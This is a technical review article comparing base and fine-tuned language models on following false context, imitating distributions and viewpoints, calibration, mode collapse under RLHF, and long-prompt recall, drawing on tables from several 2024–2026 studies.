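Among newer models, the released base and fine-tuned versions differ greatly in how often they repeat a false claim from the prompt, but mainly when the claim is short. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three pairs of base and fine-tuned models on several hundred facts, mostly about which sport an athlete plays. One type of prompt contained a single false sentence, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and then began the same sentence again for the model to complete. The other repeated the false claim in a short passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

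| Model | One sentence: base | One sentence: fine-tuned | Passage: base | Passage: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The gaps are 41 to 50 points when the prompt contains one false sentence, but only 0.5 to 12 points when it contains a false passage. Fine-tuning made these models much less likely to repeat a bare false claim, but gave them little protection against a well-written false passage.

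Both versions received the same text, without a chat template. This rules out differences in wording, but the format suits a base model better. When a sentence begins a second time, repeating it is an obvious way to continue, so some of the base models' answers may be just repetition. The fine-tuned models were also more likely to give neither the true nor the false answer. For Gemma, the number of such answers rose from 0 to 48 out of 870.

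Pandere and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that most affected the choice between the two answers. For the one-sentence prompts, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same in the base and fine-tuned versions of each model. When the researchers replaced the output of the five strongest context heads with its average, the rate of following the false claim fell by 83 percentage points in the base Gemma model and by 34 points, to nearly zero, in the fine-tuned one. Replacing randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how strongly existing components act without removing those that help the model answer from the prompt.

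*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also found that when the prompt supplied a single source, four of the five models tested followed it 94% to 100% of the time, whether their prior knowledge was certain or uncertain.

### How the wording of a belief changes the result

A claim can also be more or less confident, cite an authority or appear inside a question. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 19 such phrasings in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. They replaced the correct answer in each of 3,462 facts with a false one and wrote each false claim in all 19 phrasings, which gave 65,778 statements. They tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families and left out two that knew too few of the facts.

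After each statement, they asked two yes-or-no questions in separate prompts. If the statement said that London was the capital of France, one question asked whether Paris was the capital and the other whether London was. A model followed the context if it answered "no" and then "yes", and it followed its memory if it answered "yes" and then "no". The measure was

context-following rate = context answers / (context answers + memory answers)

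Asking two questions keeps a general tendency to say "no" from being mistaken for a belief about capitals. But the measure leaves out inconsistent answers, so it does not show which of two models is more dependable. A model with 40 context answers, 40 memory answers and 20 inconsistent ones gets a rate of 50%, and so does a model with 20, 20 and 60.

Seven pairs of base and fine-tuned models remained after the exclusions. In most of them, the base model followed the false statements at least as often as the fine-tuned version. The base model's lead was particularly large for Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose fine-tuned version followed the false statements 18.1% more on average. In the smallest Llama pair, the base model followed the false statements more when they varied in certainty, but much less when they cited a source.

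Du and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes models follow context less because it teaches them to pay more attention to instructions and examples in the prompt. This explanation is hard to accept, since paying more attention to the prompt would probably make a model follow it more.

Overall, the 16 models followed the false claim more when the prompt included a command such as "remember that", a reference to an authority, formal language or language for children. They followed it less when the prompt included a report of another person's belief, a weak expression of certainty, a question or a counterfactual. Some of this resistance reflects a correct reading of the prompt. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" can be true while Paris remains the capital, so a model that answers "Paris" has not disregarded the prompt.

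Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false statements less than smaller ones did, whereas Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues found that larger models followed flipped labels more. One possible reason for this difference is that 32 consistent examples establish a convention for the task, while a single false statement is a claim that the model can compare with what it has learned. If so, a low rate of following false statements is weak evidence about whether a model will follow an unusual labeling scheme.

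### When should a model follow a false context?

The prompt defines what a label means. If a company files delivery problems under "billing", a model that uses the word's ordinary meaning sends them to the wrong department. The changed quotations are similar, because the user has asked for a particular ending and nobody is misled by getting it. Following the prompt is the reliable behavior in these tasks, so the losses in Flan-PaLM and, less consistently, in Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence of harm from fine-tuning than a drop in agreement with false statements.

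When a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, the right answer depends on where the context came from. Suppose one sentence in a retrieved document states that a company has moved its head office from Pittsburgh to Burlington. If the document comes from the company's own records, this is probably an update that the model should use, but on an unknown web page, someone may have planted it. A model that always follows such a sentence or always ignores it will make mistakes in one of these cases.

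Pandere and colleagues describe the fine-tuned models' resistance to short claims as useful against one-line attacks but harmful when a brief update is genuine. They suggest that retrieval systems could supply more evidence with each fact. That would help with genuine updates, but they also found that invented evidence works just as well.

Du and colleagues argue that a chat assistant should adapt to a user's beliefs more than a system that has to resist misinformation should. *Task Matters* (2025) found that contradictions had little effect on tasks that required little knowledge but substantially lowered performance on those that required a lot. It concludes that blindly following the context and relying only on memory can both do harm. It also warns that language models used as graders may favor answers that agree with their own knowledge. Such a grader could mark a model down for correctly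 following a fictional or updated passage.

No fixed level of reliance on context will therefore suit every use. *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) argues for continuous control over how much a model relies on the context, because context quality varies. An operator could then set reliance high for a company's own records and lower for pages from the open web.

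## Can fine-tuned models still imitate a given person, viewpoint or random source?

A prompt can ask a model to answer as someone else would. For example, a company might show a model twenty messages from one annoyed customer and ask it to write the next one. Many different messages could come next, so the model has to infer from the examples how this customer writes and how much the messages vary. Fine-tuned models are often worse at this than their base versions. They usually pick the most likely answer about as well or slightly less well, but many give it far too much probability, so their answers vary less than the answers of the people they imitate.

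### Bringing out a skill or fitting a new source

Examples in a prompt can bring out a skill the model already has, such as translation, or supply information it could not have had, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. In-context steerability depends on using such new information. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spectrum Tuning* that fine-tuning affects this steerability differently from how it affects ordinary skills.

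To test this, the researchers built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of the tasks, the prompt shows some of one person's answers and the model predicts the next one. Other tasks contain random draws from a distribution, or interchangeable texts such as poems in the same form. The researchers compared the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. The base models received one plain prompt. The fine-tuned models received that prompt and two chat-style ones, and the researchers counted only each model's best result, which favored the fine-tuned models.

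Fine-tuning still lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons. It made no significant difference in 33 and raised accuracy in 7 (the published counts add up to 75, not 76). Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what assistants are trained for. On eight tests of general skills, run in the same way, fine-tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. This pattern fits the roughly equal few-shot scores that İrsoy and colleagues found on standard tasks.

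These results come from short prompts, which had room for only two examples on some tasks and more than 20 on others. A fine-tuned model might still adapt if it saw hundreds.

### Why the probabilities suffer more than the answers

Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. By this measure, fine-tuning did much more damage. Loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama it rose in 11, stayed level in 11 and fell in 3. The table shows two of the tasks: predicting a person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, and the number game, in which people judge whether a number belongs with a few others.

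| Task and model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: fine-tuned | Loss: base | Loss: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, Gemma | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 |
| Survey, Qwen | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 |
| Survey, Llama | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Number game, Gemma | 64.3% | 65.6% | 0.705 | 1.80 |
| Number game, Qwen | 69.8% | 71.0% | 0.697 | 1.28 |
| Number game, Llama | 62.5% | 67.5% | 0.864 | 0.770 |

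Accuracy depends only on which answer a model ranks first, while loss depends on the probability it gives the correct answer. Suppose two models each pick the right one of two answers 70% of the time. One always gives its top answer a probability of 70%, and its average loss is 0.61. The other always gives its top answer 99%, and its average loss is 1.39, because the loss on each mistake is −log 0.01, or 4.6. Giving both answers 50% every time would produce a loss of 0.69, so the overconfident model is useful for picking an answer, but its probabilities are worse than an even split.

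A model is well calibrated if answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. On the survey task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew after fine-tuning from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points for Gemma and from 2.0 to 19.1 for Qwen. For Llama, it grew only from 1.2 to 2.4 points, and on the other four multiple-choice tasks in this test, the fine-tuned Llama was better calibrated than its base version. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause severe overconfidence.

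Overconfidence matters most when someone wants a whole distribution of answers, for instance to simulate how 1,000 customers would respond. In another test, Sorensen and colleagues described a setting without giving examples and compared each model's probabilities with a target distribution, such as the answers of a surveyed population. Fine-tuning moved the models further from the target in every comparison but one of 21, Llama on random draws from an urn. The researchers first rescaled the probabilities so that the valid answers added up to 100%, so extra words such as "Sure" cannot explain the gap. This also hid a weakness of the base models, which put only about half of their probability on valid answers.

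### Random numbers, games and poems

A random source is the simplest thing to imitate, because the prompt can specify it completely. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer between 0 and 10. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the base Llama 3.1 with Meta's fine-tuned versions and three versions made with the Tulu 3 recipe. Over 1,500 valid answers per model, the fine-tuned models strongly favored 7, and most deviated from an even spread by about ten or more times as much as the base models. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so fine-tuning seems to have magnified an existing bias. Adjusting the sampling temperature did not remove the problem.

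When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, the fine-tuned models' numbers looked much more evenly spread, and those from some of the 70-billion-parameter models were more evenly spread than the base model's. This was because the fine-tuned models avoided repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and contain none only about once in 650 attempts. Every fine-tuned model most often produced no repeats, while both base models most often produced three.

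West and Potts then had the models play games in which predictable players do worse. The opponent could see the model's probabilities and always played the best reply to its most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Game and model size | Base | Meta's fine-tuned version | Full Tulu 3 recipe | Perfectly random play |
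|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock paper scissors, 8B | −21.6 | −36.9 | −40.1 | 0 |
| Rock paper scissors, 70B | −15.0 | −50.1 | −33.6 | 0 |
| Hide-and-seek, 8B | 33.8 | −13.0 | −55.2 | 71.4 |
| Hide-and-seek, 70B | 51.0 | −38.0 | −33.6 | 71.4 |

The base models did better throughout, although they were far from random. The opponent is a worst case because it can read a model's probabilities, which real opponents can't do. A program that needs random numbers can call a random number generator, so the result matters mainly as a sign of how narrow the fine-tuned models' answers have become.

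There is less evidence on creativity. Paid readers compared four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two fine-tuned versions, on four topics with five poems per model. On each topic, the base model wrote the poem judged most original but never the one judged most pleasant. Readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If graders for preference training have similar tastes, training on their choices would favor pleasant poems over original ones.

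### Predicting other people's text

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested how well models based on Llama 2 and OLMo still predict other people's text after RLHF. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next tokens higher probability. The RLHF models did worse than their base versions on web pages, scientific papers and news, and even on collections of assistant conversations, the kind of text they were fine-tuned to write.

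The researchers then trained both versions further on each kind of text. The RLHF models still did worse, so a little extra training did not restore the ability they had lost. This doesn't show that the information was gone from the weights, and Li and colleagues claim only that recovering the ability is not trivial.

They also found that RLHF models repeat long phrases across continuations, which word counts can miss. They generated 100 continuations for each of 80 short prompts and adjusted the sampling so that the base and RLHF models had similar overall variety of wording. The RLHF models' most common run of ten tokens for a prompt still appeared in 60% of its continuations on average, almost twice the share for the base model. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, an RLHF model produced nearly the same long phrases in the same order each time, with varied wording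 between them.

Li and colleagues suggest that these fixed phrases work as an outline. A model that writes a long answer has to stay consistent with what it will write later, which is easier if the later text is predictable. If they are right, coherent long answers require some narrowing. This remains a hypothesis, because the experiments show that the outlines exist but not that coherence depends on them.

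### How a small difference in reward becomes a large one

As the first section explained, RLHF can magnify a slight preference among graders. The formula behind this follows from the training objective, which for a single prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r is the reward, π₀ the starting model and β the KL penalty weight. Because r(y) equals β log exp( r(y)/β ), the two sums combine into one:

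J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) ] )

The terms in square brackets do not add up to 1, so we divide them by their total, Z. This gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best possible policy. For any two answers a and b, it follows that

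π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] × exp( ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β )

Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and one receives 0.1 more reward. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the ratio of their probabilities becomes exp(1), or a split of 73 to 27. With a weight of 0.02, the same slight preference among graders produces a ratio of exp(5), or a split of 99.3 to 0.7.

The same formula shows how a model can come to favor one number when asked for a random one. If the starting model gives all eleven numbers from 0 to 10 equal probability and the reward for 7 is 0.1 higher than for the rest, the probability of 7 rises from 9% to 21% at a weight of 0.1 and to 94% at 0.02. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it doesn't penalize the model for giving everyone the same number. If the reward were the same for every number, the optimal policy would keep their probabilities equal.

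Some papers use β for the penalty weight, but Dierking and colleagues use it for the inverse, so weights of 0.1 and 0.02 are β = 10 and β = 50 in their notation.

Fine-tuning without reward training can also narrow a model's answers. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 put most of its probability on a few answers, a pattern called mode collapse. The post's original title named RLHF as the cause, but a later correction explained that the model had probably not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned it on highly rated samples.

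Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then tested text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF. text-davinci-002 had strongly favored 97 when asked for a random integer up to 100, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across a handful of prompts, no version was consistently the most varied. The post argued that RLHF's KL penalty may protect variety, since ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. A commenter objected that the measurements covered only the next token. A model could vary its wording as much as any other and still end every story with a wedding party. The repeated phrases that Li and colleagues found show that this kind of sameness does occur in RLHF models.

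### Training a model to take one side

The released models differ from their base versions in too many ways for a comparison to show what makes them hard to steer, so Dierking and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They used questions about everyday decisions that relate to six dimensions of cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and the two answers reflect different attitudes toward uncertainty. For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for twelve runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1.

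They then tested the models in three ways on questions that the models had not seen in training. First, they checked which side a model took by default. To measure steering, they told the model to answer from one side and then, in a separate prompt, from the other, and counted a question only if the model followed both instructions. To measure recognition, they asked the model which of the two answers matched a stated view, again for both sides. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1.

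| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The steering score of 0.9% means that the model chose the trained side whatever the instruction was, so it complied only when the instruction asked for that side. When it wrote freely, the model could still argue for the opposing side, though less strongly than before. Its answers on behalf of that side fell from 6.28 to 5.12 on a scale where 7 means full agreement with the requested view and 4 is neutral.

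For the last column, the researchers took the SFT models and trained them only to recognize which answer matched a view. This restored steering and mostly left the default in place, so one can change without much change in the other. It is less certain that losing recognition had caused the models to lose steering. The recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, so practice on one may have helped with the other. After this training, seven of the twelve models also put less than 20% of their probability on the letters A and B, so comparing the two letters is less informative.

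In a second experiment, on political survey questions, SFT toward one group's answers lowered steering from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, which further weakens the link.

RLHF and DPO produced the same kind of loss on multiple-choice questions. With RLHF, the models took the trained side 52% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02, broadly as the formula predicts. Flipping a quarter of the preference labels made little difference. At the weakest penalty, the models still took the trained side by default 93% of the time, so a three-to-one majority in the labels became an almost unanimous answer. With a 55 to 45 majority, they took it 70% of the time. After DPO, steering stayed above 80% at a penalty weight of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05.

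In free writing, however, a weaker penalty did not make the RLHF models harder to steer. They became harder to steer as training went on, and some of the runs with a strong penalty ended up the hardest to steer. The reward formula therefore explains the change in the models' defaults better than their loss of steerability.

The experiment doesn't compare base models with assistants. Dierking and colleagues use "base model" for whatever model a run started from. GPT-4.1 mini was already a fine-tuned assistant, and they don't specify which versions of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 they used. Before the experiment's training, Llama-3.1 followed instructions for both sides on 88% of questions, which would be high for a model without assistant training. The results show that further one-sided training can remove steerability, including from a model that was already an assistant. They can't show how much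 ordinary assistant training removes, because that training mixes many goals and seldom makes three full passes over data promoting one view.

### Training for variety and steerability

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, starts from a base model and changes what it practices. Each training sequence comes from a single source, such as one person's survey answers, and training works as follows:

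1. Choose a source and put its examples in random order.
2. Write a description of the source, followed by the examples, as one sequence. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
3. Have the model predict each output from everything before it. Compute the loss only on the outputs and their end markers, not on the description or the questions. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because the model has nothing to base it on.
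4. Update the weights, and stop after one pass through the data.

For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits that description. If 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, the loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. For later outputs, it does best by learning from the examples it has already seen. Ordinary SFT usually shows one answer per prompt, so it gives a model little practice at either skill.

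On tasks from data sources not used in training, Spectrum Tuning lowered the loss relative to the base model in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy rose in three comparisons, fell in two and tied in ten. One of the drops was large, with Llama falling from 42.0% to 33.4% on a task about choosing flights. Spectrum Tuning matched target distributions better than the base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons and worse in one.

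It helped most when a prompt described a task but gave no examples. The researchers asked each model for 100 answers to each of 22 tasks that have many valid answers, and counted the distinct valid ones. The table gives averages over the three model families.

| Prompt | Base | Fine-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
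| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

With only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. The fine-tuned models gave mostly valid answers but kept repeating them. With three examples, the base models did much better than the fine-tuned ones, so a base model with a few examples is a strong choice for this purpose.

Spectrum Tuning also worked when applied to the fine-tuned models. Their average distance from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as for models trained from the base versions, and their loss on the multiple-choice tasks came within 8% of the standard method's. Fairly light training was evidently enough to recover the ability to match a distribution. Li and colleagues had less success with their RLHF models, but they used older models and trained them on ordinary documents instead of on repeated samples from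 one source.

However, the resulting models are weaker assistants. They perform about as well as base models on tests of general skills, and generally worse than fine-tuned ones. They also often miss exact requirements such as "In five words", so a company that needs both varied answers and a strict format would have to check each answer or use two models.

Dierking and colleagues propose changing the reward objective instead. A developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and training penalizes the model when its answers drift from that target. In theory, the best policy under this objective differs from the RLHF policy only in how often each view appears, and the relative probabilities of answers within a view stay the same. In one of two trial runs, the model's default on a rewarded value rose from 43% to 97%, while its answers on a second value moved closer to an even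 mix of views (the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24). The practical version measures the mix across all questions together, so a model could meet the target by being one-sided in different directions on different questions. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method keeps models steerable.

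## Do fine-tuned models use long prompts less reliably?

Fine-tuned models often find a single fact in a long text slightly less reliably than their base versions, but mainly when the prompt uses the chat template. The size of the loss depends heavily on the fine-tuning data, and some fine-tuning improves recall. The results below for prompts with hundreds of solved examples or dozens of rules come only from fine-tuned models, so they show how well these models handle such prompts but not whether fine-tuning made them better or worse at it.

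### Finding one sentence in a long text

In the needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must answer a question using the only relevant sentence in a long text about something else. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, gave the test to eight open-weight models from five families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. In their example, the long text is an essay about addiction, and the hidden sentence recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. Each model took 400 tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the sentence. The score was recall, the share of the expected key words that appeared in the answer.

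The researchers tested each base model, and each fine-tuned version with and without its chat template. They also supplied the start of the answer ("The best thing to do in San Francisco is"), which gives a base model a sentence to continue and keeps a fine-tuned model from beginning with a polite phrase. In a further test, they kept the template but left out the supplied start.

The table shows the error, which is 100% minus recall. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once.

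| Context window | Base | Fine-tuned, no template | Fine-tuned, template | Template, no opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K (Llama-2 7B) | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| 4K (Llama-2 13B) | 1.1% | 3.9% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| 8K | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 8K | 0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| 8K | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 32K | 0% | 1.0% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| 32K | 0% | 0.7% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| 128K | 13.1% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 5.3% |

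With the template, the fine-tuned version made more errors than the base model in six of the eight pairs. Adding the template raised the error rate of every fine-tuned model, from 1.2% to 5.1% on average, although the increase for Llama-2 7B was within the variation between prompt wordings.

The weights are identical with and without the template, so these extra errors mean that the template masked the ability to find the sentence, not that fine-tuning erased it. Wordy answers are an unlikely cause, since the models received the start of the answer and could write up to 50 tokens. Without the template, four fine-tuned models still made 0.7 to 2.8 points more errors than their base versions. That could be a small real loss or the result of using these models in a format they rarely saw in fine-tuning.

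### How the template shifts attention

When a model produces a token, each attention head takes a weighted mix of information from earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues measured how much of this weight went to the user's text and how much to the start of the answer. With the template, every model put less weight on the user's text and more on the start of the answer. The researchers excluded the template's own markers and rescaled the remaining weights, so the lower weight on the user's text can't be explained by weight going to the markers.

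However, this result comes from one attention head in a middle layer, chosen because it gave the user's text the most weight without the template. Choosing the head this way makes that weight more likely to fall when the template is added. The shift in attention also appeared in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 on texts short enough for perfect recall, so it does not cause failure by itself.

An experiment on the two Llama-2 models gives better evidence of a causal link. In one attention head per layer, the researchers multiplied the weight on everything except the user's text by a factor below 1, then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If the user's text starts with 60% of the weight and the factor is 0.5, the text's share rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%.

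With one prompt wording, Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 0.921 of the key words with the template, 0.938 with the template and this adjustment, and 0.958 without the template. The adjustment recovered almost half of the loss. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers chose whichever of six factors gave the best needle score.

After the adjustment, scores fell slightly on DROP, a reading test that requires the model to find several facts and then add, sort or count them. The 13B model dropped from 46.2% to 45.8%, and the 7B model by less than 0.1 points. Both drops are small enough to be chance, but forcing a model to attend to the user's text could plausibly interfere with tasks that also depend on the model's own intermediate work.

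### Marking the examples that need the prompt

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to training examples whose answers hardly depend on what the user wrote. Goyal and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why models come to rely less on context. Lee, Yoon and colleagues likewise found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained on examples with a supporting text attend more strongly to the text they receive.

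The proposed repair marks the training examples that do depend on the user's text:

1. Run an already fine-tuned model over the training conversations. For each token of an answer, find the head in a middle layer that gives the user's text the most weight.
2. Average these weights over the answer. If the result is above 0.6, add a special token to the end of the user's message.
3. Fine-tune the base model on all the conversations, marked and unmarked.
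4. When a later request depends on a supplied text, add the same token to it.

The experiments covered three base models and three instruction datasets. The table shows Llama-2 7B after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with the marker. These needle tests use the template and do not supply the start of the answer.

| Dataset | Answers marked | Needle recall | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
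| ShareGPT | 10% | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 18% | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 23% | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.78 → 6.23 |

Needle recall rose in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, stayed level in two and fell in one. SQuAD scores rose in all nine, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. General answer quality on MT-Bench fell in three, including the ShareGPT run above. Wang and colleagues warn that the marker may also lead the model to learn other features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially when few examples are marked.

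Before the repair, the same base model recalled 33.8% of the key words when fine-tuned on ShareGPT and 98.5% when fine-tuned on UltraChat, at the same text lengths. A developer's choice of data can therefore matter far more than the decision to fine-tune. The share of marked answers doesn't fully explain the difference, because WizardLM has the highest share but gave lower recall than UltraChat, even on texts of at most 1,000 tokens.

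### When the loss is in the weights

Removing a template can't undo every loss. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, in which most layers compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary and only a few standard attention layers can access individual earlier tokens. They fine-tuned the same models either on ordinary instructions or on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. The table shows HypeNet-9B's recall on two harder versions of the needle test with 256K-token prompts.

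| HypeNet-9B | Harder needle test | Hardest needle test |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 67.2% | 52.0% |
| After ordinary instructions (Tulu 3 data) | 78.4% | 86.8% |
| After math reasoning | 9.4% | 22.8% |
| Math reasoning, with earlier query and key weights | 19.6% | 42.6% |

Ordinary instruction training improved recall, while reasoning training greatly reduced it, but only on long prompts. On the hardest test with 32K tokens, the math-trained model's recall rose from 53.0% to 98.2%.

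For the last row, the researchers restored the earlier query and key weights, which control where a model attends, in the math-trained model's standard attention layers. This recovered part of the recall and lowered the score on GSM8K's school math problems only from 62.3% to 59.3%. In the 2-billion-parameter HypeNet, restoring only the value weights, which determine what a layer takes from the tokens it attends to, made recall worse. Reasoning training had apparently overwritten part of what controls where the model attends, and reversing that requires the earlier weights.

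Zhou and colleagues attribute the damage to the structure of the training text, in which each step of a worked solution depends mostly on the steps just before it. If each step depends only on those steps, the training signal on the link between two tokens is at most C · exp(−d/W), where d is the distance between them and C and W are constants. With W = 100, the limit for tokens 1,000 apart is about 1/22,000 of the limit at zero distance. Training then strengthens short links and does little to maintain long ones.

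This argument relies on a strong assumption, because solutions often refer back to the original problem. Training on reasoning data also was not always harmful. After HypeNet-5B was trained on OpenThoughts-3, another reasoning dataset, its recall on the hardest test at 256K tokens rose from 75.2% to 91.4%. Restoring the earlier query and key weights lowered it to 79.4%.

The length of the training examples may matter too. *Priming* (2026) reports that SFT at a length of 32K tokens lowered the long-prompt performance of 8-billion-parameter hybrid models by 3% to 6%. For the 32-billion-parameter hybrids, the developers ran SFT on the same data at 128K tokens and found no loss on short prompts. Standard models may lose less than hybrids because they have many more layers that can look back at individual tokens.

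### Harder tasks and hundreds of examples

Finding one sentence is only a small part of using a long prompt. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of task with prompts of 8K to 128K tokens. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 100% at every length on the original needle test, in which a model must find one sentence in a long text. But from the shortest prompts to the longest, its score for ranking passages by relevance fell from 67.0 to 14.0, and its score for answering with citations fell from 36.3 to 2.9. A small change in needle recall after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle these tasks.

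As with short prompts, base models are at a disadvantage when given only an instruction, and many long-prompt benchmarks include no solved examples. *PolicyLong* (2026) tested base models on HELMET but ran LongBench-v2 only after supervised fine-tuning, because that benchmark's format requires instruction-tuned models. Yen and colleagues added two solved examples to most prompts and found that both base and fine-tuned models benefited considerably. Wang and colleagues' needle test supplies the start of the answer, which suits base models much better than a bare instruction does.

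HELMET also includes a much larger version of the K7 and Q2 sorting task. Its five classification tasks have between 6 and 151 labels, and Yen and colleagues replaced each label with a number, so a model has to learn the codes from the prompt. They filled the available length with solved examples, divided equally among the labels. The table shows average accuracy for some of the fine-tuned models.

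| Fine-tuned model | 8K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 68.6% | 80.2% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 79.8% | 88.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 70.8% | 57.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.6% | 87.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4 | 80.8% | 76.5% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.2% | 56.6% | 28.1% |

Several fine-tuned models learned arbitrary codes well and kept improving as the prompt grew, which is evidence that fine-tuning does not generally prevent this kind of learning. Mistral-Nemo improved even though its score on HELMET's recall tests fell from 99.9 to 14.6 over the same range of prompt lengths. A model fails a recall question if it misses the one hidden fact, but it can miss some examples in a classification prompt and still choose the right label, because the prompt contains many examples of each label.

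Yen and colleagues noticed that many open-weight models beat closed ones at this task and suggested that heavy instruction tuning might be the reason. The evidence for this is thin, because closed and open models differ in many other ways and the two Qwen models moved in opposite directions despite being from the same series. Running each base model on the same prompts would test the idea directly.

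### Eighty rules at once

A prompt can also be demanding because it contains too many instructions. In July 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five current models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules never changed, including a word-count range and an exact first word and closing sentence. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay counted as perfect only if it broke none. The table shows the share of perfect essays, with 160 essays per entry.

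| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

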